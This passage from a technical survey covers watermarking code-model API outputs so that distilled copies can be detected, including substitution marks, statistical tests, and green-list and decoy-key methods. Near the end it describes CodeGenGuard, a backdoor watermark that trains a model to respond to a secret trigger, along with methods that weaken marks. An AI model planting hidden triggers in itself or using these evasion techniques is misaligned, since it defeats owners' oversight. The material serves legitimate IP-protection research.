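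The claim about overhead is plausible, because similar editing programs are fast. *Efficient and Universal Watermarking for LLM-Generated Code Detection* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes one called ACW, which was built to identify AI-written files and takes less than a tenth of a second per program. ACW turns the code into a syntax tree, works out which of its 46 rewrites apply, sorts those in a secret order and applies the first $n$. To check a file, the detector repeats the same rewrites, and if none of them changes anything, the file counts as marked. An unmarked file can pass by accident, but if each rewrite has a 50% chance of changing nothing, six in a row will change nothing only 1.6% of the time.

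ACW's rules work better for marking single files than for detecting copied models. One rule orders the two sides of an addition according to a hash of their text, so `a + b` may become `b + a` while `x + y` stays the same. As with a green list, a student model would have to learn many separate preferences, one for each pair of names. With a rule such as "always write `list()`", it would have to learn only one, which every affected answer repeats.

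The same difficulty affects the scheme in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026), which hides a 24-bit identifier in a Python file by choosing between equivalent forms of code and between styles of variable name. A secret key determines which bit each place in the file carries, so the same file may contain `list()` in one place and `[]` in another. A model trained on many such files might learn to mix the two forms, but it has no obvious way to learn the identifier. Choi and colleagues test files rather than trained models.

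Many APIs send an answer to the customer while the model is still writing it, which makes editing harder because the editing program may need to see the rest of the code first. In Python, for example, assigning a value to `list` anywhere inside a function makes `list` a local variable throughout that function. If the program has already substituted and sent `x = list()`, and the model writes `list = load_items()` ten lines later, the function will crash. The owner must either hold back each function until it is complete or avoid such substitutions.

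### Four families of substitution

Yang and colleagues sort the substitutions they use into four families, drawing partly on ToSyn. The conditions in the last column follow from the rules of Python and its libraries.

| Family | Usual form | Marked form | Behaves the same if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit default argument | `print(x)` | `print(x, flush=False)` | `print` is Python's own function |
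| Alternative syntax | `x = {}` | `x = dict()` | nobody has redefined `dict` |
| Library alias | `np.sum(x)` | `numpy.sum(x)` | the file imports NumPy under the name `numpy` |
| Third-party function | `sum(x)` | `np.sum(x)` | NumPy is available, the numbers fit its types, and later code accepts a NumPy number |

Explicit default arguments are the easiest family to extend. Many functions have optional arguments, and the documentation lists their default values. Writing out a default value changes the text of the call but not what it does. Alternative syntax offers fewer choices because the language fixes them.

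A library alias is a name the programmer gives to a library when importing it. To change `np.sum` to `numpy.sum`, the editing program must also change the import line. This works for a complete file, but customers often ask for a few lines to paste into a file that already begins with `import numpy as np`. The name `numpy` is not defined there, so the pasted line crashes. Third-party functions carry a similar risk because they may require a library the customer has not installed.

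In *CodeMark*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2023) use a similar set of substitutions to mark datasets of code, so that a dataset's owner can detect models trained on it. They add a substitution that names an argument explicitly, changing `open(file, 'w')` to `open(file, mode='w')`. All their substitutions fit on one line. They avoid renaming variables because a badly chosen name looks out of place, and rewriting whole loops because some models are poor at learning patterns that span many lines. Both reasons apply equally to an API watermark that a student model has to learn.

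Sun and colleagues also showed marked code to 22 people with at least a year of programming experience, who had much more trouble spotting the substitutions than spotting inserted dead code (code that never has any effect). Code completion models trained on the marked dataset lost only 0.6% on a text-similarity score and 0.1% on exact matches. The quality of a model trained on marked answers would therefore give a competitor little reason to suspect a watermark.

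### Why useful substitutions are scarce

A student can learn a substitution only if the marked form appears often enough in its training data. Yang and colleagues identified more than 1,000 default-argument patterns in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. Only 34 of them had a frequency above 0.1% in CodeSearchNet-Python, a dataset of more than 450,000 functions from public repositories.

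A pattern with a frequency of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 functions. The attackers in the feasibility study sent 2,000 queries to copy a model's ability to write code, so they would have collected about two examples. Millions of queries would yield thousands of examples, but these would be spread among many more unmarked calls to other functions. The owner cannot make the attacker ask for a rare function while collecting training data, although the verifier can later write test prompts that require one.

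Yang and colleagues' own remedy is to insert dead code into the training data for a backdoor watermark. For example, they add a loop that runs zero times and contains `round(x, ndigits=None)`. This method would suit an API poorly, because paying customers would find pointless loops in their programs.

The owner also needs a form that unmarked models seldom use. Yang and colleagues gave two unmarked models 100 prompts for each of four substitutions. The models wrote `list()` in 14 or 15 answers and `dict()` in 17 to 19, but `range(0, x)` in only two to four and `flush=False` in none. A suspect model that often writes `flush=False` would be much more unusual than one that often writes `list()`. But a customer is also more likely to question the unnecessary setting in every `print`.

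Some of the most common substitutions are also among the least safe. In files of about 94 lines, Choi and colleagues found an average of 8.1 places to reverse the two sides of an operation such as `a + b`. These made up 37% of all the places where their scheme could change the structure of the code. They found only 0.3 places per file to rewrite a check for Python's empty value, `None`. Reversing an addition is safe for ordinary numbers, but Python also uses `+` to join text, where the order matters.

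These limits leave the owner with a fairly short list of frequent, safe and inconspicuous substitutions. An attacker can compile nearly the same list and reverse every substitution on it before training.

### Where equivalent code stops being equivalent

Researchers often call a transformation semantic-preserving without checking it closely. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) found 94 such transformations in 28 publications. The researchers implemented 39 from four of the publications, applied them to a dataset of C functions and inspected up to 20 results for each by hand. Of the 39, 23 sometimes changed what the code did. Some of these failures may come from applying the rules to code their designers did not have in mind, but a model owner who uses published substitutions to mark an API's answers would face the same problem.

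Several substitutions that watermarking papers list as equivalent change the code's behavior on ordinary inputs. The `parseInt` example is in JavaScript and the others are in Python.

| First form | Second form | Example | First result | Second result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `isinstance(x, int)` | `type(x) == int` | `x` is `True` | `True` | `False` |
| `max(a, b)` | `np.max(a, b)` | 3 and 5 | 5 | Error |
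| `max(a, b)` | `np.max(a, b)` | -3 and 0 | 0 | -3 |
| `parseInt(s)` | `parseInt(s, 10)` | `"0x10"` | 16 | 0 |
| `[]` | `list()` | after `list = [1, 2]` | Empty list | Error |
| `'%d' % x` | `'%d'.format(x)` | `x` is 7 | `'7'` | `'%d'` |
| `a + b` | `b + a` | `"ab"` and `"cd"` | `"abcd"` | `"cdab"` |

The first case arises because Python treats `True` and `False` as a special kind of integer. `isinstance` counts a special kind of a type as that type, but a direct type comparison does not, which is why Python's documentation recommends `isinstance`.

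The two versions of `max` look alike but interpret their arguments differently. Python's `max(3, 5)` compares two numbers. NumPy's version searches a single array, and its second argument is an axis, the direction in which to search. A single number has no axis 5, so NumPy reports an error. The third row is more dangerous because NumPy does accept axis 0 for a single number. Programmers often write `max(x, 0)` to turn negative values into zero, but after the substitution the program keeps running and returns the negative value.

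The published list includes adding a base of 10 to JavaScript's `parseInt` as an example of making a default argument explicit, but 10 is not quite the default. Without a base, `parseInt` reads the prefix `0x` as the start of a hexadecimal (base 16) number. With a base of 10, it reads the zero and stops at the letter. The text-formatting example in the list is a mistake, because `format` uses `'{:d}'` rather than `'%d'`.

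None of these mistakes affects Yang and colleagues' main experiments, which use only `list()`, `dict()`, `range(0, x)` and `flush=False`. But `list()` and `dict()` can still fail if the customer has reused those names, as beginners often do.

Other substitutions work only in certain languages or versions. In Java, `s.split(x)` and `s.split(x, 0)` do the same thing, but in JavaScript the second form returns an empty list, and in Python it returns the text unsplit. Python's `zip(x, y, strict=False)` matches `zip(x, y)` only from version 3.10, and earlier versions reject the `strict` argument. The API's provider seldom knows which version a customer runs.

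A substitution can also produce the right value but change data elsewhere in the program. Choi and colleagues treat `x = x + 1` and `x += 1` as equivalent, which is true for numbers. For lists, `items = items + [0]` creates a new list, while `items += [0]` changes the existing one, so the extra zero also appears anywhere else the program uses that list.

Choi and colleagues' opening example has a similar flaw. They rename a function's input from `num_val` to `NumVal` and state that the marked code produces identical output for all inputs. It does if the caller writes `check_prime(7)`, but `check_prime(num_val=7)` now fails. They tested fidelity by checking whether the marked files still parse, meaning that Python accepts the syntax, and all 1,750 did. This does not show that the programs still work, because `"cd" + "ab"` parses just as well as `"ab" + "cd"` but produces a different string.

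One of ACW's rewrites can break a class, a template from which a program creates objects. The rewrite adds a second constructor, the function that sets up each new object, on the assumption that the program will never run the addition. But Python keeps only the last constructor in a class. In the published example, the added constructor takes one value and comes after the original, which takes three, so any code that creates an object with three values would crash.

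Some recent work tries to train a model to avoid such errors instead of writing rules. In *SWaRL*, Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a code model by reinforcement learning, with one reward for a detectable watermark and another based on compiler feedback. They report that the marked code remains fully functional. A compiler can catch invalid syntax and, in some languages, a value of the wrong type. It will not detect text joined in the wrong order, so an owner would still need to run the programs.

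### Checking substitutions before and during use

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines two versions of a program as equivalent if, for every possible input, they return the same value or raise the same error and have the same visible effects on the outside world. If one version finishes, the other must finish too. Their running times may differ.

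Mahmud and colleagues rewrote entire code repositories and found that the effect of a small change can depend on code far away. Another file may have redefined a built-in function. The types of `a` and `b` may be clear only from the place where the program creates those variables. A program may also inspect its own variables or functions as it runs, in which case adding an unused variable can change its behaviour. These situations are rare, but the researchers changed thousands of places in a single repository and were likely to encounter one somewhere, so they attached conditions to each transformation.

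An API can follow the same approach with each answer:

1. Parse the code. If the parser reports an error, return the answer unmarked.
2. Search the syntax tree for possible substitutions. A plain text search could also alter a `[]` inside a comment or a quoted message.
3. Check the conditions for each substitution, such as the types and number of arguments, the imported libraries and any redefined names. If a condition cannot be established, leave that place alone.
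4. Change only the necessary characters, then parse the code again.

The last step avoids regenerating the whole file from its syntax tree. Python's standard `ast` module does not store comments, so rebuilding the file that way would delete all the customer's comments.

An API often cannot complete the third step because it has only the prompt and its own answer, not the rest of the customer's project. This is less of a problem for some substitutions than for others. Changing `range(n)` to `range(0, n)` works wherever the original called Python's own `range`, because the function name stays the same. Changing `[]` to `list()` is riskier because it introduces a name that the customer's code may have redefined.

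These checks are quick enough to apply to every answer. Before putting a substitution on the list, the owner should apply it to a large collection of programs and run their tests. Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 transformations separately, at every suitable place in three large Python projects. None of the projects' roughly 43,000 tests changed outcome. They call this evidence rather than proof, because the tests do not cover everything the projects can do.

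The amount of reassurance depends on how many relevant cases the tests include. If a substitution breaks a share $f$ of the programs it changes, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent programs is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 1,000 changed programs fails, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. An API that makes that substitution in a million answers a day could still break up to 3,000 of them.

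Pass@1, the usual measure, can hide failures because it includes programs that the watermark didn't change. If a substitution applies to 2% of the programs in a benchmark and breaks a tenth of those, Pass@1 falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, which looks harmless. The owner should save each answer before marking it, run the same tests on both versions, and count the answers that passed before marking but failed afterwards. If the tests are reliable, the watermark caused each of these failures.

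Yang and colleagues measured pass@1 for two small code models with and without ToSyn. They generated 200 answers for each task and averaged the ToSyn results over their four substitutions.

| Model | Benchmark | Unmarked | With ToSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-350M | HumanEval | 21.54% | 18.72% |
| CodeGen-350M | MBPP | 13.97% | 13.97% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1B | HumanEval | 45.91% | 45.32% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1B | MBPP | 39.59% | 38.64% |

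Three of the four differences are below one percentage point, and Yang and colleagues see little harm in these results, but the 2.8-point drop for CodeGen on HumanEval needs an explanation. Equivalent substitutions applied to the same answers could not change pass@1. If the marked and unmarked scores came from separate sets of answers, chance would typically account for a difference of about 0.3 points, because HumanEval's 164 tasks produce 32,800 answers per set. The substitutions are among the safest available, so the more likely cause is an error in the editing program or in how the researchers processed the answers. Comparing individual answers before and after marking would have identified the cause.

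Unit tests also miss certain kinds of failure. If a test checks that a function's result equals 5, both `sum([2, 3])` and `np.sum([2, 3])` pass, but the second returns a NumPy number, which Python's standard `json` module cannot save to a file. Python's integers can also grow without limit, while NumPy's usual integers have only 64 bits, so adding $2^{62}$ to itself with `np.sum` gives a negative number. Few test suites include numbers that large.

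Benchmark tasks are also mostly short, standalone functions, so they seldom show what happens when a customer has redefined a name, uses an older version of Python or calls a function with named arguments. An owner can cover some of these cases by testing on complete projects, as Mahmud and colleagues did, and by writing tests meant to break each substitution, such as one that uses `True` for `isinstance`.

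Even truly equivalent code may be harder to work with. When Mahmud and colleagues asked AI coding agents to fix bugs in the rewritten repositories, success rates fell by as much as 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark. Their rewrites included dead code and double negatives, so a few uses of `list()` should do far less harm. But customers increasingly give generated code back to an AI system for further changes, and pass@1 does not measure whether the watermark makes those changes harder.

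### Marking one function

The following Python function measures the gaps between successive readings. It returns a label for each gap, along with the size of the largest.

```python
def label_gaps(readings, prefix):
    labels = []
    largest = 0
    for i in range(len(readings) - 1):
        gap = abs(readings[i + 1] - readings[i])
        largest = max(largest, gap)
        labels.append(prefix + str(gap))
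    return labels, largest
```

Suppose the owner's secret list contains four substitutions: `list()` for `[]`, `range(0, n)` for `range(n)`, `np.max` for `max`, and `b + a` for `a + b`. The editing program finds five places to consider.

| Place | Proposed change | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `[]` | `list()` | Apply, because nothing in the answer redefines `list` |
| `range(len(readings) - 1)` | `range(0, len(readings) - 1)` | Apply, because the call has only one argument |
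| `i + 1` | `1 + i` | Apply, because `range` produces integers |
| `max(largest, gap)` | `np.max(largest, gap)` | Skip, because NumPy would treat `gap` as an axis |
| `prefix + str(gap)` | `str(gap) + prefix` | Skip, because this joins text |

The API then returns this version:

```python
def label_gaps(readings, prefix):
    labels = list()
    largest = 0
    for i in range(0, len(readings) - 1):
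        gap = abs(readings[1 + i] - readings[i])
        largest = max(largest, gap)
        labels.append(prefix + str(gap))
    return labels, largest
```

With readings of 3, 7 and 5 and the prefix `"gap "`, both versions return the labels `gap 4` and `gap 2` and a largest gap of 4. This test would also have caught both rejected substitutions, because NumPy would have reported an error at the first gap and reversing the text would have produced `4gap `.

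A test with constant readings and an empty prefix would miss both faulty substitutions. If all the readings are 5, for example, every gap is zero, and `np.max(0, 0)` correctly returns zero. If the prefix is empty, the order of the text makes no difference.

The accepted use of `list()` still carries a risk that testing this function alone cannot reveal. If the customer pastes the code into a file that contains `list = load_items()`, the marked function crashes, although the original would work. The owner can drop `list()` whenever the API does not receive the whole file, but then loses a fairly common place to put the mark. `range(0, n)` is the better choice here because it introduces no new name and unmarked models seldom write it.

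## Testing a suspect model for the mark

An owner who marks a code model's answers by writing `list()` instead of `[]` can test a suspect model by giving it unfinished programs that need an empty list. If the suspect writes `list()` far more often than models not trained on the marked answers, it was probably trained on them. The comparison uses the same statistics as a medical trial that compares two groups of patients.

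### A test for one substitution

The verifier works through five steps:

1. Before sending the suspect anything, write down the substitution, the prompts, the control models, the number of answers and the p-value that will count as positive. A dated copy left with an outside party can later show that the verifier did not search for whichever pattern happened to look unusual.
2. Write prompts that lead a model to a place where either form would do.
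3. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, to the suspect and to the controls, which are models that did not train on the marked answers.
4. Find the first such place in each answer and record which form appears there. Set aside answers that contain neither.
5. Compare the two shares with a one-sided test, which treats only an excess of the marked form as evidence.

For the second step, Yang and colleagues cut off existing programs just before the substitution. A prompt ending in `print(value` needs no further help, because the model can only close the bracket or add something to the call. A prompt ending in `x =` could continue with a number, a dictionary or almost anything else. They therefore put a comment one line above that describes what the code should do without using either form:

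```python
def read_names(path):
    # initialize an empty list
    names =
```

The rest of the prompt should not contain `[]` or `list()` either, because models tend to copy the style of the code they are given. If the suspect model accepts only chat messages, the verifier can ask it to finish the function.

Yang and colleagues then compare the same model's answers with and without a secret trigger, since theirs is a backdoor watermark. An API watermark has no trigger, so the verifier has to compare the suspect with other models. If the suspect uses the marked form in a share $p_s$ of $n_s$ places and the controls in a share $p_c$ of $n_c$ places, the test score is

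$$z = \frac{p_s - p_c}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_s} + \frac{1}{n_c}\right)}},$$

where $p$ is the share in both groups taken together. A score above 2.33 corresponds to a p-value below 0.01.

| Suspect | Controls | z | One-sided p-value | Positive at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 6.6 | 0.00000000002 | Yes |
| 25 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 1.8 | 0.04 | No |
| 100 of 400 | 60 of 400 | 3.5 | 0.0002 | Yes |

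The last two rows show the same rates, 25% against 15%, but one has four times as many answers, which doubles its score. The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when one of the counts is very small, as it would be for `flush=False`, which unmarked models almost never write. An exact test avoids this problem. *PromptMark* (2026), which marks files through the first letters of their variable names, uses an exact calculation for fewer than 30 observations and the approximation for 30 or more.

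### How many answers the test needs

A suspect that scores 25% may still be a copy whose makers mixed the marked answers with other training data. Suppose that unmarked models write `list()` 15% of the time and that a student trained only on marked answers would write it 95% of the time. (Yang and colleagues measured 95% in ToSyn-marked answers themselves, so a real student may fall short of it.) If only a tenth of the relevant training examples carry the mark, and the student's habit grows in proportion to that share, the expected rate is

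$$0.15 + 0.10 \times (0.95 - 0.15) = 0.23.$$

The proportional growth is an assumption. How much of a substitution mark students really inherit is a matter for experiment.

To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference at the 0.01 threshold, the verifier needs about this many opportunities from the suspect and the same number from the controls:

$$n = \frac{\left(2.33\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 1.28\sqrt{p_s(1-p_s) + p_c(1-p_c)}\right)^2}{(p_s - p_c)^2}$$

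Here $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two rates.

| Share of training examples with the mark | Expected rate in the student | Opportunities needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 35 |
| 25% | 35% | 120 |
| 10% | 23% | 620 |
| 5% | 19% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 53,000 |

A few hundred short answers cost little, so a mark diluted to a tenth can be detected affordably. Testing for a mark diluted to 1% is still affordable, but the mark then makes a difference of less than one percentage point, and small differences in style between innocent models could easily be larger.

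Testing for a form that unmarked models rarely use takes fewer answers. If a tenth of the data were marked, the test would need about 160 opportunities at a natural rate of 1%, rather than 620 at 15%.

The relevant share of marked answers is their share of the training examples that contain the choice. Marked answers might make up 2% of a student's training data but half of the Python functions in it that start with an empty list. The verifier should also use ordinary random sampling if the suspect's API allows it. At temperature zero a model always takes its most probable token, so a student that gives `list()` a 23% probability at every prompt would never write it.

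### What an innocent model would do

More answers cannot correct a wrong estimate of the natural rate. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with the synonym watermark of He and colleagues, whose test assumes a fixed natural rate for the chosen words. Sander and colleagues ran the test's original code on instructions and answers that carried no watermark. The p-value was 0.76 with 10 lines and 0.16 with 100, but it fell to 0.0000002 with 500 lines and about one in a trillion with 1,000. The assumed rate was slightly wrong, and with enough text that small error produced a significant result.

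Measuring the rate in control models is better than assuming it, but the formula for $z$ still assumes that all innocent models share one rate. Suppose their rates average 15%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points between models. A suspect at 25% is then only two standard deviations above average, which is not rare. Collecting 4,000 answers each from the suspect and the controls would raise $z$ from 3.5 to about 11 without making it any less plausible that the suspect is innocent.

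If the suspect's makers built on a public model, that model is the most informative control because it shares most of the suspect's tendencies. An earlier release of the suspect is useful for the same reason, if it predates the marked answers. Models released before the owner began marking cannot have been trained on marked code, but they may reflect older programming styles. Recent models avoid this problem, but some may have been trained on marked code from the public web, which would raise the controls' rate and make a real copy harder to detect.

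The verifier could avoid assumptions about how styles vary by ranking the suspect among many control models. With 20 controls, a suspect that ranked first would have a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.05. A p-value of 0.01 would require 99 controls, and there are probably not that many independently developed code models.

### Repeated answers and repeated tests

The formula also assumes that every answer is a fresh piece of evidence. Suppose the verifier collects 400 answers by sending 20 prompts 20 times each. Some prompts will favour `list()` more than others, so answers to the same prompt resemble one another. If their correlation is 0.3, each set of 20 carries as much information as

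$$\frac{20}{1 + 19 \times 0.3} \approx 3$$

independent answers. The 400 answers are then worth about 60, and the score of 3.5 shrinks to about 1.4. One answer to each of 400 different prompts avoids most of the problem. So does counting only the first opportunity in each program, since a model that has written `list()` once will probably write it again further down. Some dependence remains if many of the prompts are near-copies of each other.

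An owner with four substitutions and ten suspects has 40 tests to run. Even if all ten suspects are innocent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.01 is $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or 33%, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk to 1% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.00025, which requires a score of 3.48. In the example with a tenth of the data marked, the number of opportunities needed rises from about 620 to 1,090 per group.

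To test whether one suspect learned any of the four marks, the verifier can instead combine the four p-values using Fisher's method. It adds their logarithms and compares the total with what chance would produce, so several moderately low p-values together can be stronger evidence than any of them alone. Sander and colleagues use it to combine tests in different languages when the owner doesn't know which language the suspect's makers collected. The method requires independent tests, so each substitution should have its own prompts.

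### Looking for a green list

An owner who watermarks code by biasing the model's choice of tokens can adapt the green-token count used for marked files to test a suspect model. Sander and colleagues adapted the count to trained models. They had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 watermarked pairs of instructions and answers. The green list contained a quarter of the vocabulary and changed with the two preceding tokens. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs.

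Checking all of the suspect model's output for green tokens works poorly, because the suspect can have learned to prefer green tokens only after token pairs that appeared in its marked training text. After other pairs, its choices are unrelated to the green list and add noise. Sander and colleagues therefore have the marked model write new text, collect the token pairs in it, and count only the suspect's tokens that follow one of those pairs. In a trial where 1% of the training data was marked and the owner had kept a copy of it, this filter lowered the p-value after 75,000 tokens from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-12}$. The improvement was much smaller in a trial where the owner did not have the training data.

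The test must also count each combination of context and token only once and exclude tokens whose context already appeared in the prompt. Without the second rule, a suspect that quotes a marked prompt looks as if it had learned the mark. Sander and colleagues tested a model that was not trained on marked text, using prompts that contained it. The average p-value was below $10^{-30}$ without the full set of rules and 0.42 with them, close to the 0.5 expected of a clean model. The risk of a false positive is greater for code, because a model asked to repair a marked function will return most of it unchanged.

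With access only to the suspect's answers, the owner could detect the mark reliably if at least 10% of the fine-tuning data carried it. This took around 10,000 queries and 1.5 million generated tokens, of which 600,000 remained after filtering. Two things made the job much easier:

- **The suspect's weights.** The verifier can feed marked text through the model and record which token it considers most likely at each point. The p-value then fell below $10^{-5}$ with only 5% of the data marked.
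- **A record of the answers sent to the suspect's makers.** By repeating the same prompts, the owner could detect a share of 1% from the suspect's answers alone, with a p-value below $10^{-10}$.

The second advantage is a reason for an owner to store answers that go to suspicious accounts, where its privacy commitments allow this.

The mark is much easier to detect in a student model when fewer preceding tokens determine the green list. Sander and colleagues compared windows of one, two and four tokens after training students only on marked text. With 30,000 scored tokens, the typical p-values were about $10^{-44}$, $10^{-10}$ and 0.04. A longer window creates many more contexts, so each one occurs less often in training and the student has less chance to learn its list. Further fine-tuning on text written by people also weakened the mark, raising the p-value of a test that used the model's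 weights from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-8}$.

### A green list learned from coding answers

Sander and colleagues trained their students on general instructions. In *Can Watermarks Be Used to Detect Large Language Model Intellectual Property Infringement*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on marked answers to coding questions and tested it with three sets of prompts. One of their watermarks picks a new green list after every token, and the other, Unigram, uses the same list throughout.

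| Test prompts | z, list set by the previous token | z, one fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| The coding questions used in training | 5.6 | 27.6 |
| Other coding questions | 5.1 | 24.6 |
| General questions | 1.2 | 11.2 |

The verifier therefore doesn't need the attacker's prompts, but does need prompts of the right kind. The first watermark barely showed in answers to general questions, although the model had learned it well enough to show it in code. Longer windows again did worse. The scores on new coding questions were 2.1, 1.2 and 0.2 with windows of two, three and four preceding tokens. These results are encouraging for code, but chat models usually answer coding questions with both code and explanation, so some of the mark may be in the explanation.

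The fixed list has a drawback of its own. If a few very common tokens, such as the comma, happen to be green, every model's text will contain too many green tokens. Suppose the list covers 25% of the vocabulary, but 27% of the tokens in ordinary text are green. An innocent model that writes 20,000 tokens would score

$$z = \frac{0.27 - 0.25}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}}\sqrt{20{,}000} \approx 6.5.$$

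A short window has the same problem to a lesser degree. LIDet, a method by Zhao and colleagues, corrects for it by sending the test prompts to other models, called anchors, and adjusting the threshold according to the green share in the anchors' answers. LIDet also chooses prompts that the anchors answer with varied tokens and similar green shares.

Zhao and colleagues tested LIDet on 320 fine-tuned models, half of them trained on marked answers about code or mathematics. With general questions as prompts, LIDet classified 92.2% of the models correctly, compared with 62.5% for randomly chosen prompts and a fixed threshold. Most of the improvement came from the adjustable threshold. For models fine-tuned on answers about code and tested with coding questions, accuracy reached 98.8% with the changing list and 100% with the fixed list.

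These figures come from favourable conditions, since all the fine-tuning data for the positive cases carried the mark and no further training followed. With general prompts and the changing list, LIDet also wrongly flagged 5 of the 40 unmarked models trained on coding answers, and with coding prompts it flagged one. An accusation of copying needs a much lower error rate. The researchers used a lenient threshold for this watermark, and they estimated the natural green share from only two anchor models, which made it uncertain.

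### Comparing the real key with decoys

The scarcity of control models matters less if the verifier compares keys instead. An innocent model should not favour the owner's secret key over other keys from the same random generator, and the owner can generate as many of these decoy keys as it likes. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on this idea.

WM-Basin, the test by Chang and colleagues, looks for the watermark in how text would change a model's weights. They found that training on marked answers moves a student's weights both in the direction any student takes when it learns the task and in a much fainter direction that depends on the key. The verifier usually can't see the suspect's weights, so WM-Basin estimates these directions from the suspect's answers, in three stages.

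The first stage uses a small clean model called the probe. For any text, the verifier can calculate the gradient, the list of small weight changes that would make the probe more likely to write that text. The verifier averages the gradients of the suspect's answers. It then has the owner's model answer a separate set of prompts under the real key and under 999 decoy keys, and averages the gradients for each key.

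These gradients look alike at first because they mostly reflect the subject and format of the answers. In the second stage, the verifier therefore collects answers from 43 clean models, finds the 100 directions in which their gradients vary most, and removes those directions from every gradient.

In the last stage, the verifier measures how closely what is left of the suspect's gradient points in the same direction as each key's. With $M$ decoys, the p-value is

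$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key}}{M + 1}.$$

If the real key beats all 999 decoys, the p-value is 0.001, the lowest possible with that many decoys. The ranking requires no formula for how an innocent model should behave.

Chang and colleagues tested WM-Basin on students distilled from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that solves mathematics problems. The watermark was *TextSeal* (2026), which draws each token using one of two secret keys. They trained up to 50 students for each of 24 model designs, which ranged from 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, WM-Basin detected 79% of the students when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. On the same answers, the older test by Sander and colleagues detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively.

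Chang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to students that failed to learn the task. This fits the smallest models, which solved about 1% of school mathematics problems, but there are exceptions. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 87% of the problems, yet WM-Basin detected only 24% of its copies with the three-token watermark. For one Gemma model with the one-token watermark, the older test detected 88% of copies, compared with 7% for WM-Basin.

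The main experiments did not include a student distilled on marked code. In the closest experiment, 100 students trained on marked mathematics were given coding prompts. The table shows how many students each test detected at a 1% false positive rate with the one-token watermark. The last two rows cover students that were tested on mathematics again after further training on unmarked data.

| Test prompts or further training | WM-Basin | Older test |
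|---|---|---|
| New problems from the training dataset | 100% | 49% |
| Competition mathematics | 74% | 49% |
| School mathematics | 14% | 13% |
| Code | 5% | 19% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% |
| Further training on mathematics in eight languages | 16% | 34% |
| Further training on code and science | 1% | 15% |

WM-Basin did little better than chance on code. The older test did somewhat better, perhaps because one-token contexts such as brackets and numbers are common in both subjects. We can infer little from these results about how WM-Basin would perform on a student trained on marked code. But they show that the verifier should test the skill the suspect's makers probably wanted to copy, and that a negative result on another subject is very weak evidence against copying.

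The last row is more troubling, because a company that distils a model will often go on to train the student on other data. Training on 1,900 unmarked answers about code and science, as many as the marked answers each student had learned from, was enough to stop WM-Basin from detecting the mark. A test that used the students' weights still detected 82% of these students, but it was run on the same answers they had trained on, which a verifier would not normally have. On other prompts, its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points.

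Other changes to the student weakened detection less. Storing the weights at lower precision (8 bits) or deleting the smallest 10% of them lowered WM-Basin's score by at most three percentage points. Reinforcement learning left almost all students detectable, although these runs involved only 10 to 20 students each and barely changed the weights. Diluting or rewording the marked training data hid the mark better. With the three-token watermark, WM-Basin did no better than chance when a tenth or less of the training answers carried the mark, and it passed 90% only when three quarters did. When another model moderately reworded the reasoning before training, WM-Basin detected at most a third of the students, even at a 5% false positive rate. The rewording did not make the students worse at mathematics.

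The ranking controls false positives on average over all the keys an owner might draw, but the owner has only one. At a nominal rate of 5%, the test wrongly flagged 4.3% of the clean models' sets of answers with the typical key and about a quarter with the worst of the 1,000 keys. Chance alone would seldom push the worst key's rate above 13.5%. An owner should therefore try a key on many clean models before using it to mark anything. Preparing the 1,000 keys took about 450 hours on a single graphics processor, and testing each suspect then took less than two hours.

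Decoys could also help with substitution marks. Suppose an owner has 12 safe substitutions and applies three chosen at random from the 220 possible sets of three. The verifier measures how far the suspect exceeds the controls on each of the 12 substitutions, adds up the excess for every set of three, and ranks the real set among them. An innocent model may use `list()` unusually often, but its coding style is unrelated to the owner's random draw, so the real set has a 1 in 220 chance of ranking first. If it did rank first, the p-value would be 0.0045, without any assumption about how much coding styles vary. The owner would need a dated record of the draw and would have to leave the other nine substitutions unused.

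## Measuring whether the mark survives distillation

The sample sizes for testing a suspect model rest on the assumption that a student trained only on marked code would write `list()` about as often as the marked API does. Yang and colleagues ran the most direct check of this for code. They copied two small code models, tested the copies for three watermarks, and then tried to remove the marks with further training. The watermarks were ToSyn, CodeMark, and their own CodeGenGuard, which they built for a different situation, in which a company publishes its model's weights and someone redistributes a modified copy without permission.

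### How CodeGenGuard works

CodeGenGuard is a backdoor watermark. The owner chooses one substitution, such as `list()` for `[]`, and trains the model to make it only when the prompt begins with a secret trigger. The trigger is eight tokens long and looks like scrambled code. One published example is `write else print  printend)}`.

The training data contain 5,000 functions in which the owner has made the substitution and 95,000 ordinary ones. Training alternates between three steps:

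1. A second model, called the shadow model, plays the part of a thief. It learns to match the marked model's next-token scores on ordinary code.
2. A search algorithm adjusts the trigger so that both the marked model and the shadow model become more likely to write the marked form after it.
3. The marked model learns to write the marked form after the trigger, and ordinary code after no trigger or a random one.

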